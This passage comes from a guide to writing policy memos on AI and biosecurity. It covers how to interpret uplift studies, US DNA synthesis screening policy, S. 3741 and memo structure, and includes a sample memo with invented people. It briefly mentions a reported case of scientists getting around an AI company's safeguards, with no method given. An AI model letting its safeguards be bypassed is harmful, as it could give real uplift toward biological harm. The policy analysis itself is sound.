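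ITIF's article quotes the forecast with its time frame, but then leaves the time frame out of its argument. It says that experts had since studied the subject more closely and reached "a different assessment", and it cites the RAND and OpenAI studies. But those studies tested the models of 2023, and Amodei was talking about models that did not exist yet, so their results could not show that his forecast was wrong. The results did count against people who claimed that chatbots had already made bioterrorism easy, and ITIF's criticism of those people is fairer.

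Advocates of regulation can make the opposite mistake. A member who reads out "in the next few years" from a 2023 warning in November 2026 moves the deadline from the middle of the decade to the end. If people repeat the warning every year without its date, it can never turn out to be wrong. The member should say "in 2023, Anthropic's chief executive warned that within a few years", which prompts listeners to ask what has happened since.

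The Active Site trial did not find that 2025 models helped beginners complete the lab work. But Amodei's warning depended on a lack of guardrails, and the companies strengthened theirs in 2025. If an attack has not happened, that may be because the forecast was too pessimistic, because the safeguards worked, or because few people want to carry one out.

Company forecasts change too. OpenAI published its "mild uplift" result in January 2024. By June 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting that OpenAI expected some successors to o3 to reach the high-risk level in its safety policy. A staffer relying only on the first document would have been giving out-of-date advice within a year and a half. The second statement was a forecast of how OpenAI would classify its own models, so it is not evidence that those models had helped an attacker.

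### Whether people have exaggerated or understated the risk

Some of these errors overstate the risk and others understate it, and experts still disagree about which kind has done more damage. In August 2026, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* described the size of the risk as "hotly debated".

Peppin and colleagues give the most detailed sceptical case. They argue that finding information is only an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. At the time, they knew of no study that had tested how better information affected those later steps. The studies that compared AI with the internet had found no significant benefit from AI, and some of the published methods lacked the detail needed to check them. They concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern, and recommended that researchers examine all the steps and pay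 more attention to specialised biological models.

The point about later steps holds up well, and the Active Site trial has since given it some support. But Peppin and colleagues sometimes make the error they criticise. Their table lists the statistical significance of one Anthropic result as unclear, but the caption says every study with an internet comparison found a "non-significant" increase. They also go from small studies that detected no benefit to claiming that chatbots do not "meaningfully increase" the risk. Three of the four studies in their table involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so those three were not fully independent.

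Other sceptics warn against regulating too early. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University said at an event reported in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) that producing biological weapons is "very complex" and that governments need to understand what biological AI models can do before regulating them. ITIF adds that early proposals, such as a ban on openly available models, would have seriously harmed innovation without solving the problem.

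People who favour earlier action reply that proof may come too late. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it is not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. Brent and McKelvey argue that flawed tests may raise the risk by creating a false sense of security. At the same 2024 event, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged governments to listen to what developers expect from the next generation of models. She and her co-authors wanted governments to evaluate the most worrying biological models before release.

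OpenAI's reply does not fully answer the sceptics' argument, because Peppin and colleagues ask for better tests and do not propose waiting for an attack. The more serious difficulty is that new models arrive faster than trials can test them. If officials act only on firm evidence about current models, they may never act, because such evidence always describes older models. But if they act on forecasts alone, nothing limits how much regulation a frightening forecast can justify. The two sides disagree mostly about two questions that no uplift study can settle: how burdensome a safeguard would be if the danger turned out to be small, and how quickly anyone could introduce it if the danger turned out to be large.

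A legislator may reasonably ask who has an interest in the answer. Several of the sceptical paper's authors worked for AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral, which could face the cost of new rules. Two of the classroom study's five authors belonged to organisations that work on biosecurity or DNA screening. OpenAI tested its own model. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but a brief that mentions them on one side should also mention them on the other.

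### A check for each error

Most of these checks take a few minutes with the original paper, and the methods section is usually the best place to start.

- **Knowledge reported as skill.** Find out what the participants physically did. If they only answered questions, write "answered questions about laboratory work" and leave out "in the lab".
- **A null result reported as safety.** Look for the number of participants and the interval. Write "did not detect a difference", say what the study compared, and check whether a second source is only citing the first.
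- **An exercise reported as a measurement.** Look for a comparison group. If there isn't one, describe what happened and do not use the word "uplift".
- **A design result without its limits.** State what the designed virus or molecule affects and whether anyone made it and tested it. Put a date on any claim about what AI tools cannot do.
- **A forecast without its date.** Give the speaker, the year, the period and any condition. Replace "in the next few years" with the actual years.

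## From a finding to a recommendation

An official cannot tell what to do from an accurate finding alone. For example, beginners with AI did far better than those without it on biology tasks at a computer. That result is about people using chatbots, while a proposal that Congress require DNA suppliers to screen their orders concerns different companies and a different step. The writer has to explain how the finding supports the proposal, because an aide who repeats the proposal without that reasoning will struggle to answer the first hostile question.

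### The links in a recommendation

The reasoning has seven links, and a true statement can fail to support a recommendation at any of them.

- The finding: what a study observed. A benchmark score can't support a rule that assumes AI has replaced laboratory skill.
- The threat: who might do what. Biological agents account for 0.02 percent of terrorist attacks in history, according to a study cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. That does not justify ignoring them, since the worry is a rare attack that kills a great many people.
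- The step: where a measure would interrupt the threat. If a chatbot only repeats a textbook, making it refuse leaves the textbook on the shelf.
- The actor: who has authority over that step. NIST can write a test for screening software, but it cannot order a private laboratory to buy from suppliers that pass.
- The instrument: the law, rule or budget line that the actor would use. A proposal to make developing a biological weapon a crime fails here, because a 1989 law already did so, with a maximum penalty of life in prison.
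- The cost, and who pays it. Having a specialist review every DNA order might catch more dangerous ones, but it would also delay a large number of harmless ones.
- The check: what would show that the measure had worked. Nobody could ever show that a recommendation to "strengthen biosecurity" had failed.

It also helps to ask whether the recommendation would change if the finding were reversed. If it wouldn't, the recommendation has some other basis, which the memo should state.

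### Synthesis screening in November 2026

Synthesis screening passes that test. The June open letter, which FAI helped organise, calls the evidence on AI and present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, which was already reason enough to screen orders, and AI adds urgency. A memo that bases the case for screening on AI uplift will therefore look wrong if the next trial finds no uplift, even though screening would still be justified.

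Screening is meant to stop a person who has a dangerous sequence and needs a company or a machine to make it. AI design tools matter because they could generate harmful sequences that do not closely resemble any on existing lists. Screening does not stop someone who obtains a pathogen another way.

A writer needs to know the policy of 5 November to name the actor and the instrument in a recommendation. It requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified suppliers. The duties phase in and take full effect in October 2027. NTI points out two features that the 2024 framework lacked. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

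The policy leaves a good deal uncovered:

- It does not reach privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening.
- It applies to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones, but they don't have to.
- It applies only in the United States. ChinaTalk puts about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers in China.
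- It places duties on suppliers and their customers and, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models or design tools.

Biosecurity specialists still welcomed it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought it would make misuse harder but found some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who raised the point about older machines, also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in either a natural or a deliberate pandemic.

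### What S. 3741 would add

A funding condition cannot close most of these gaps, which is why advocates want a law. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the main Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), on 29 January.

| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their orders | Companies that make and sell DNA, or sell synthesis machines, to anyone in the United States |
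| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, liability for defrauding the government | Civil damages of up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation |
| Testing | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers | Audits, with simulated attacks at random intervals |
| Records of orders | At least eight years | No express duty |
| Duties on AI developers | None clearly stated | None |
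| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
| Who can undo it | A later administration | Congress |

Gene synthesis screening shows why the last row matters. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), and the next administration scrapped that framework within about a year. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that such "policy whiplash" weakens companies' incentive to invest in screening, and that Congress should put the requirement in law.

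A briefing can support a screening law and still point out problems in the current bill. The June letter called for screening and record-keeping, and one of its organisers told Fortune that he hoped Congress would now pass S. 3741. But the bill does not expressly require suppliers to keep records, although its audits would be hard to run without them. Its definition of a supplier covers foreign companies selling to Americans but not American companies selling abroad, whereas NTI wants both covered. It names resellers of machines but not resellers of DNA. It would replace earlier federal screening guidance only if that guidance was voluntary, so a grantee might have to follow both the new law and the November policy. The enforcement clause also cites paragraph (a)(5)(C), which does not exist. A committee aide would probably find a short list of such problems more useful than another endorsement.

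### Cost and checking

Screening costs suppliers money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, admits this in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and adds that a competitor that skips screening may win the order. His argument supports requiring every supplier to screen, because a voluntary system puts the careful ones at a disadvantage.

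Opponents say that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could burden small companies, according to Quartz (2026). S. 3741 partly addresses these objections by allowing exemptions for clearly harmless products, faster review for universities with a good record, and government help with ambiguous results. But it does not set a lower standard for small firms. To persuade a skeptical office, a writer needs an estimate of the cost per order, preferably from a small supplier.

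The November policy places demands on universities and NIST as well as suppliers. Esvelt expects it to create a great deal of work for university biosafety staff, and Endy doubts that NIST has secure funding for the work it must do quickly. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Researchers can therefore ask the members of Congress who handle NIST's budget to fund the testing, a modest request that needs no new regulatory law.

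Setting a deadline for a requirement does not guarantee that the requirement will work. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, described a federal standard that was due to change on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would have had to identify sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble. The promised guidance had not appeared by 2 October, so suppliers faced the deadline without an agreed way to show that they had met it.

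Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped pay for the Active Site trial, has published targets that someone could check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) calls for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate buyers still get DNA cheaply and easily. The 80 percent target seems too low on its own, since an attacker needs only one careless supplier and will not choose at random. To address this, the paper adds that outsiders should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through, a condition that will be much harder to measure than the percentages.

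Monrad and colleagues also accept that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. Few people who make recommendations state what would change their minds. Doing so takes only a sentence and gives an office a reason to call back when the facts change.

### What the end of the Congress means for the ask

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then dies. If S. 3741 has not passed, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the 120th Congress under a new number, and the committee's members may have changed after the November elections. The June letter's request that Congress "act this session" also expires that day.

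In the House, H.R. 10197, which NTI would like Congress to merge with S. 3741, was only introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. H.R. 3029, which supports voluntary standards, has gone further. It moved from the House to the Senate on 21 July, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The bill's progress suggests that Congress finds it easier to agree on improving tests than on requiring their use.

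In late November 2026, a researcher could still ask an office to help attach screening text to a larger bill that has to pass before the session ends, if one is still open to changes. That is a long shot for a text with unresolved problems. From January, the request should name the content, because the old number will mean nothing:

> "Please cosponsor a bill that requires every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States to screen orders and customers and keep records."

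S. 3741 gives the Commerce Department a year to write its rules, so even if the bill became law in early 2027, the rules would come in early 2028, after the November policy is fully in force. A member who wants something sooner can ask OSTP how it will encourage screening of privately funded orders. The policy mentions this screening but includes no means of enforcing it.

### The July policy on high-risk research

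Staff may confuse the screening policy with the White House's July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. Such research aims to make, makes or seriously risks making certain harmful changes to a biological agent, such as helping it spread more easily, and could significantly harm society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy bans federal funding for this research, but that some possible cases can remain eligible after extra review. The policy replaces a system based mainly on lists of pathogens with one based on risk, and universities must now assess all their life-science research against it. The 120-day deadline for agencies to issue guidance falls in the second half of November.

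The policy applies when researchers plan to make a computer-designed agent that meets the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit purely computational work, including building the design software, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. A recommendation for federal review of design tools before anyone uses them therefore needs a new policy instrument, and probably a different actor, because agencies can't require that review by enforcing the July policy.

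### A weaker chain: the computing threshold

The 2023 order on AI that led to the first screening framework also included a direct attempt to regulate biological models. It required companies to tell the government about the training, security and safety testing of very large AI models. For most models, this requirement began at 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic) during training. For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, it began at 10²³, a thousandth as many. These thresholds were interim, to be used until the Commerce Department set better ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

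The reasoning began with the sound finding that AI models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. Computing power is also convenient for regulators because a company can estimate it before training begins. The reasoning is weaker when it moves from this finding to the threat, because a biological model's potential for harm depends heavily on which data it learned from and what it can do, and computing power measures neither.

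A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of units of training data. Take two invented models, each with 10 billion parameters:

- One learns from 1.5 trillion letters of DNA: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²², just under the line.
- The other learns from 2 trillion letters: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³, just over it.

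Only the second developer would have to report, even if its data came entirely from crops and the first developer's came from human viruses. Evo 2, a real model that the Arc Institute released a month after the order was revoked, was trained with about twenty times the threshold amount of computation. As a precaution, its developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, but under the order they would still have had to report the model.

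The word "primarily" also caused trouble. A general-purpose model could train on more biological data than a specialised one and still be subject to the higher limit, because biology made up a small share of its training. Jurisdiction was another problem. In January 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI identified one protein model that exceeded the biological threshold, by a factor of six, and its developers were in China.

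Researchers disagreed about how much these faults mattered. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by proposing that regulators use computing power only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and use other evidence to decide what happens next.

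Heim and Koessler's defence fits the order fairly well, because the order required reports and did not ban or license anything. A crude measure is tolerable when a mistake only means extra paperwork. The same number would be much harder to defend as the point at which a university needed permission to train a model. Someone proposing a new threshold should therefore explain what happens to a developer who crosses it, and who can change the number when it goes out of date.

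### Matching measures to actors

A single measure rarely works against every kind of attacker, so some strategies start with the attacker. RAND (2026) set out nine measures in August. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example by letting only approved users work with the most sensitive models. One expands screening of biological materials and the people who buy them. Three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and rapid response to outbreaks. The other two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

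RAND argues that denying access to materials and information may stop a lone person with little money or expertise. A state programme or well-funded group can get round these barriers, so raising the cost of an attack or the odds of being caught may work better. This is partly why an office should not expect synthesis screening to stop a government, and why that limit is not an argument against screening. Wormuth, the president of NTI and a signatory of the June letter, also describes screening as one part of a layered defence.

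The strategy is less helpful to a legislator who has time for one amendment, because its list of nine items does not show which to fund first. Its announcement also states as fact that AI "is lowering" the barriers to an attack. The evidence for this is stronger for access to knowledge than for beginners' ability to do laboratory work, so a memo can draw on the strategy without repeating that claim. RAND argues for starting now because some safeguards take years to build, which would be true even if the barriers were falling slowly.

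*Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), by Steph Batalis and published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is broader in scope. It describes routes to biological harm with or without AI and the policy tools that could interrupt them. RAND's list is more useful to an official who has already decided to act on AI-enabled attacks, while CSET's is more useful to one who is asking whether the problem needs an AI rule at all. Both lead to similar recommendations on synthesis screening, because a supplier can check an order without knowing whether AI helped to design it.

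### Who benefits from the recommendation

An official who reads the June letter may notice that AI companies are asking Congress to regulate another industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that their chief executives wanted safeguards against a threat "that their own technology has helped create". ChinaTalk, which supports screening, lists among its advantages that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and that it costs AI developers little. A critic could say that the letter lets AI companies look responsible at little expense to themselves.

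Josh Wentzel of FAI replied that the DNA industry had itself called for the rules. The record supports him. The leaders of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and Sen. Tom Cotton's office lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among those endorsing S. 3741. People with no obvious reason to exaggerate what AI can do also signed the letter, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Not all AI companies have tried to avoid duties of their own. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments require leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a public agency.

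But the DNA companies have interests too. Those that already screen would gain if their cheaper competitors also had to pay for screening. Aclid, which also endorsed the bill, sells screening software. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, as a challenge for screening policy. Small suppliers and university laboratories may see the costs differently, and a researcher should talk to some of them before telling an office that "industry supports this".

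None of these interests undermines the argument, because DNA suppliers are still the ones who can check an order. The letter is good evidence that major suppliers could accept a mandate, but it does not show that AI developers need no duties of their own. A legislator can reasonably support screening and then ask the companies that signed what they will do about their models.

### Informing and advocating

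Even a complete chain from finding to recommendation includes judgements that research cannot settle, such as how much inconvenience to legitimate scientists is acceptable for a small reduction in a catastrophic risk. Researchers disagree about whether they should make those judgements for officials. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes results and leaves others to use them, while a science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to a preferred option, and an honest broker tries to widen or clarify the range of options.

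Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as though the science required it, but not to open advocacy. An example of stealth advocacy is "The evidence shows that Congress must pass mandatory screening." The evidence shows that the November policy leaves out private buyers, but whether Congress should regulate them also depends on costs and values. A clearer version would be: "The policy leaves out private buyers. We think Congress should cover them, because the cost to suppliers is small compared with the harm it could prevent."

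He also explains when facts alone are enough. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so knowing its location largely settles what to do. In a debate about abortion, people want different things, so no measurement will settle it. Screening falls between the two, because almost everyone wants to prevent a biological attack, but they disagree about regulation, the cost to small firms and how far to trust federal agencies.

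An honest broker might offer three options on screening: let the November policy take effect and see how it works, pass voluntary standards like those in H.R. 3029, or require every supplier to screen. The page would give the likely effect, cost and main uncertainty of each. This approach suits an undecided office, a committee with members on both sides, or the Congressional Research Service, which cannot recommend anything. It also protects the researcher's access if power changes hands. But a list of options can mislead as easily as an argument, for example when the writer lists a favourite alongside two options that nobody supports. Pielke thinks a group with varied views is usually better at this role than one person.

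The case for a single ask is mostly practical. An aide with ten minutes before the next meeting can act on one request, and a sponsor of S. 3741 who wants help fixing its definitions does not need a list that includes doing nothing. Researchers who have studied a problem for years may also know which option is best, and giving only a neutral list would withhold that knowledge. The drawback is that offices that disagree with the request may discount the evidence too. None of the five trials with policymakers compared a list of options with a single ask, so the choice depends on judgement and on what the office wants.

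The choice can have legal consequences too. In the United States, a charity that contacts a legislator and takes a position on specific legislation is generally lobbying, which tax law limits but does not forbid. Nonpartisan analysis that presents the facts fully and fairly is an exception, so an organisation should decide before it starts writing which kind of document it wants to produce.

A researcher can present the options fairly and, in the same document, say which one they would choose and why. An aide who disagrees with the choice can still use the rest of the document.

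## Building the memo, the brief and the one-page summary

Whether a document should recommend anything depends partly on what kind of document it is. Assistants expect a memo to make a request, while members of Congress expect a research note from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) to provide only background.

| Format | What it is for | Usual length | Main reader | Does it recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
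| Decision memo | Helping one person make one decision | 1–2 pages | A named assistant or official | Yes, one action |
| Policy brief | Explaining the evidence on an issue | 2–4 pages, longer in journals | Anyone working on the issue | Sometimes |
| Leave-behind | Reminding an office what a meeting was about | 1–2 pages | Staff who attended, and colleagues who did not | Usually |
| Legislative research note | Giving every office the same neutral background | About 2 pages | Members and staff of all parties | No, it sets out options |
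| Written evidence to a committee | Answering a committee's questions on the record | A few pages, within the committee's limit | Committee members and staff | If the committee wants it |
| Comment on a proposed rule | Changing particular wording before an agency finishes it | As long as the changes require | The officials drafting the rule | Yes, point by point |

These lengths are customs, and they matter less than clear writing. A review by Diana Arnautu and Christian Dagenais of the University of Montreal reached that conclusion about policy briefs, according to a summary by Research to Action, a website about putting research to use. The review also found that briefs with overly general proposals are unlikely to lead to action.

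The categories overlap in practice. Hopkins's article on synthesis screening appeared as a policy brief, but it recommends specific measures, such as using federal purchasing rules to make suppliers screen.

An organisation may need several formats for one subject. When the advocacy group ARI wrote to the White House science office in July 2025, officials had to draft a whole screening framework, so ARI sent a long document with numbered recommendations. ARI also called the safeguards "commonsense", a word from the president's order. Six months later, it explained one bill to Congress in a two-page handout.

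A comment to an agency can be narrower still. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), from the research consortium EBRC, dealt with how to assess screening and how often to update the standards. That focus is sensible when the president has already ordered officials to write a policy, because they can adopt a better test but can't act on an argument that no policy should exist.

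### The parts of a memo

A decision memo usually has eight parts, and each should let the reader do something.

A specific subject line, such as "Request to cosponsor DNA screening for all buyers", lets an assistant decide whether the memo is theirs to handle and find it again later. "AI and biosecurity" is too general because it would fit many other documents in the folder.

The bottom line up front comes next and gives the conclusion and the main reason for it. An assistant who stops reading there should still be able to tell the legislative director what the memo is about. The same lines should include the ask, naming an action the office can take so that it can answer yes or no.

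The "why now" part helps the assistant judge whether the matter can wait. Giving the date of an upcoming event is more useful than saying the problem is urgent. The evidence that follows should allow the assistant to answer when the legislative director asks how anyone knows this, and two or three facts are usually enough.

The part on objections and cost tells the office what the other side argues before an opponent calls. On screening, the other side includes the House Science Committee, whose bill supports voluntary standards. A writer might answer the cost objection with the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which lists several free screening tools. The paper also claims that many in the industry favour mandatory screening, but a footnote shows that this rests on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken out for it. A writer can safely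 use the list of tools but should not present the claim about industry opinion as a survey finding.

The next step should be small enough to do this week without committing the member to anything. It could be a question to an agency, like those in the letter from the Office of Sen. Ossoff, and need not involve a bill. The contact details come last and should be for someone who knows the subject and will answer the phone. This is also a good place to say who pays for the work.

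This order comes from the experience of people who work with Congress. The closest experimental support for it is the email trial, in which far more state legislators opened the message than clicked through to the brief.

### A first draft and a finished memo

A researcher who wanted Congress to extend screening to privately funded buyers might begin like this. The people and offices in both versions are invented.

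> **Subject:** AI, biological risk and nucleic acid synthesis screening
>
> More research is needed, but in the meantime we recommend strengthening screening requirements for nucleic acid synthesis and, where appropriate, extending them, with due regard to the burden on industry. We reviewed NSTM-6, two legislative proposals and recent research on how much large language models and biological design tools add to users' capabilities, and conducted eleven interviews with stakeholders. The evidence is mixed, and results from computer studies may not hold in the laboratory, but AI could lower some barriers to misuse for some actors under certain conditions. NSTM-6 is welcome but limited in scope. The treatment of older benchtop synthesis devices and the definition of "sequences of concern" also merit attention.

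A colleague could defend every sentence of this at a conference, but an assistant could not act on any of it. The finished memo has about 250 words:

> **To:** Dana Reyes, legislative assistant, Office of Senator Hale
> **From:** Dr Ruth Okafor, Lakeside University
> **Date:** 23 November 2026
> **Subject:** Request to cosponsor DNA screening for all buyers
>
> We ask Senator Hale to cosponsor a bill in January requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States to check its orders and customers before delivery. Current federal policy does not cover private buyers.
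>
> **Why now.** Under a White House policy of 5 November, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy only from suppliers that make these checks. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not make the checks. S. 3741, which would cover these buyers, will lapse on 3 January unless it becomes law first.
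>
> **Evidence.** Scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, so the case for checks does not depend on AI. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology says AI could design harmful sequences that current checks miss. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely an attack is. Checks would not stop someone who obtains a dangerous virus another way.
>
> **Cost.** Suppliers would pay, and some orders would take longer. We have no reliable estimate for small suppliers. Voluntary standards would cost less, but suppliers could ignore them.
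>
> **Next step.** Could you ask Senator Cotton's office by 4 December whether it plans to reintroduce S. 3741? We can send suggested corrections to the text.
>
> **Contact.** Ruth Okafor, 555-0142. We receive no money from AI or DNA companies.

The draft opened with the method because scientific papers do. Its request came in the last sentence, where a busy reader might miss it. The finished memo leaves out the literature review and the eleven interviews. Dr Okafor can describe them if the assistant asks how she reached her view.

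The draft also used six terms that most assistants would have to look up. One of them, NASS, is also ambiguous. In Hopkins it means nucleic acid synthesis screening in general, while in the CRS note it means the November policy. "Check its orders and customers" is a few words longer but clear.

The draft's sentence about AI has six hedges: "possible", "under certain conditions", "could", "potentially", "some barriers" and "some actors". Together they make the claim so weak that nobody could disagree with it, and they still don't show what is uncertain. The finished memo states two specific limits, each in its own sentence: nobody knows how likely an attack is, and screening does not block every route to one.

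The sentence "It is recommended that screening requirements be strengthened" also leaves out who recommends the change, who would strengthen the requirements and how. In the finished version, a senator cosponsors a bill and companies check orders. Writing in the active voice helps mainly because the writer must find out who would have to act.

"Further research is needed" was cut because it gives the office a reason to delay a decision that Dr Okafor thinks should not wait. The points about old benchtop machines and sequence definitions describe real problems, but they were cut too because they belong in the list of corrections she offers to send.

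The cost paragraph is new. It includes the admission about small suppliers, even though this may feel like a weakness, because it would be worse for the senator to hear it first from a small supplier in the state. The next step is modest because the writer does not know who will sponsor the bill in the new Congress, and the assistant can find out with one email.

With a few changes, the same material makes a leave-behind. Colleagues who missed the meeting may read it, so it needs a line on what synthetic DNA is and another on who supports the request. The FAI page on the June open letter is a useful source for the second. A policy brief would need more work, because many of its readers will not have agreed to consider a bill. It should describe the alternatives fairly, including waiting to see how the November policy turns out.

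### How published documents handle the same problem

A one-page summary of a long report has a different purpose from a memo. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Anticipating Biological Risk”*, for example, lists four gaps in current policy and four considerations, then gives a link and an email address. One of the gaps is that oversight is stronger for federally funded research than for other research, which is close to the problem in Dr Okafor's memo. But CSET does not name anyone to close the gap or set a deadline. It also advises that tradeoffs between safety and legitimate research "should be carefully considered", without specifying by whom.

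That is acceptable in a page meant to help people decide whether to read the report, but the page would be a poor one to leave with an office after asking for a vote. An assistant could still borrow its point that a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't remove all the risk. Opponents of screening are likely to tell offices the opposite.

NTI's article about the November policy, written for a general audience, is closer to a memo. Short labels such as "Why it matters" and "The limited scope" let readers skip to the part they need. NTI ends by asking the sponsors and committee leaders to merge the Senate and House bills, so only assistants in those offices would know what to do next.

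The two-page handout on S. 3741 from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), is closer to what most advocacy groups leave behind. It starts with the problem, lists political developments and then explains the bill. Senator Hickenlooper's office also opened its one-page summary of an earlier screening bill, *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023), with "The Problem", so congressional staff will find the layout familiar.

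The handout's best part is its account of the bill. It states that the Secretary of Commerce must write the rules within one year, and it lists the maximum penalties. Staff could use it to answer most initial questions. The list of political developments also helps an office see that it would not be alone in supporting the bill.

However, the handout contains no request for action. The person who delivered it may have made one aloud, but a colleague who picks up the page next week will not have heard it. The handout also has no section on cost, and it gets the bill's name wrong, since the U.S. Senate text is the "Act of 2026". That mistake is small, but it makes a careful reader question the rest.

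Its most striking claim is that "approximately 100,000 people worldwide can now successfully engineer pandemic viruses". The sentence cites no source and leaves unclear whether "can" means only having suitable training or also having a laboratory, materials and enough time. The electronic version links to a paper on AI and bioterrorism that may be the source, but someone reading a printed copy can't follow the link. If the member repeats the number at a hearing and someone asks where it came from, the assistant will have no source to give.

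Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), a four-page advocacy document on AI risk, is longer than the handout and avoids its main fault. It begins with a paragraph headed "Bottom line" and ends with numbered next steps. The first step is to request a briefing, and the document gives a name and email address for one of the two briefings it suggests. A single office could do that the same afternoon. The other steps are to direct two government departments to treat superintelligent AI as a threat to national security, and to support an international treaty. No single office can give the departments that order, so a reader may conclude that the request is unrealistic and skip the easy step as well.

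Torres also drops important details from claims. The first page attributes an estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational catastrophe" to Anthropic's chief executive, but the last page attributes it to "the CEOs building these systems". On biology, the briefing claims that AI "crosses the threshold for meaningfully helping produce known biological weapons", but does not name the model, the test or the organisation that set the threshold. An assistant cannot tell whether a company took a precaution or someone showed that beginners could produce such weapons with AI's help.

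The Congressional Research Service (CRS) note on AI and biosecurity is almost the reverse of Torres's briefing. The version updated on 16 November 2026 gives the concerns about AI and the doubts about them, then offers Congress a range of options. Congress could advance what the open letter's signatories want, examine the industry's own rules, turn the new policies into law, write something different, or leave the matter to the executive branch and oversee it. CRS does not rank these options, so Republican and Democratic offices can rely on the same note.

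Neutral options still need careful reading. If Congress turned the November policy into law as it stands, the law would not cover private buyers. The note doesn't mention this or S. 3741, so an assistant who read only the note would not learn that a bill to cover those buyers already exists. A memo like Dr Okafor's is useful because it goes further than the research note can.

### Why every claim needs a date

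An earlier version of the same note, dated 16 July 2026, did include S. 3741. In it, the Congressional Research Service also wrote that, "as of July 2026", it could not determine whether the White House had replaced two policies, one on risky research and one on DNA screening. The White House issued the research policy later that month, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The screening policy followed in November.

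CRS handled this well by dating the statement and admitting what it did not know. With its date, the sentence remained accurate even when it was old, but anyone who copied it without the date would have been wrong by August.

H.R. 3029, the voluntary-standards bill, went to the Senate five days after the July note came out. By November, CRS had removed both that bill and S. 3741 from the note and was referring to what the next Congress might consider.

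Smaller changes are easier to miss. CRS wrote in July that AI "could be used" with biological design tools to help design drugs, and in November that it "is being used" for this. CRS also removed a sceptical quotation from the chemist Jennifer Doudna, who had said she did not see chatbots "coming up with a brand-new idea", and added Anthropic's September report of scientists getting around its safeguards. Both versions have the same title and reference number, so a citation of "the CRS note" without a date could refer to either.

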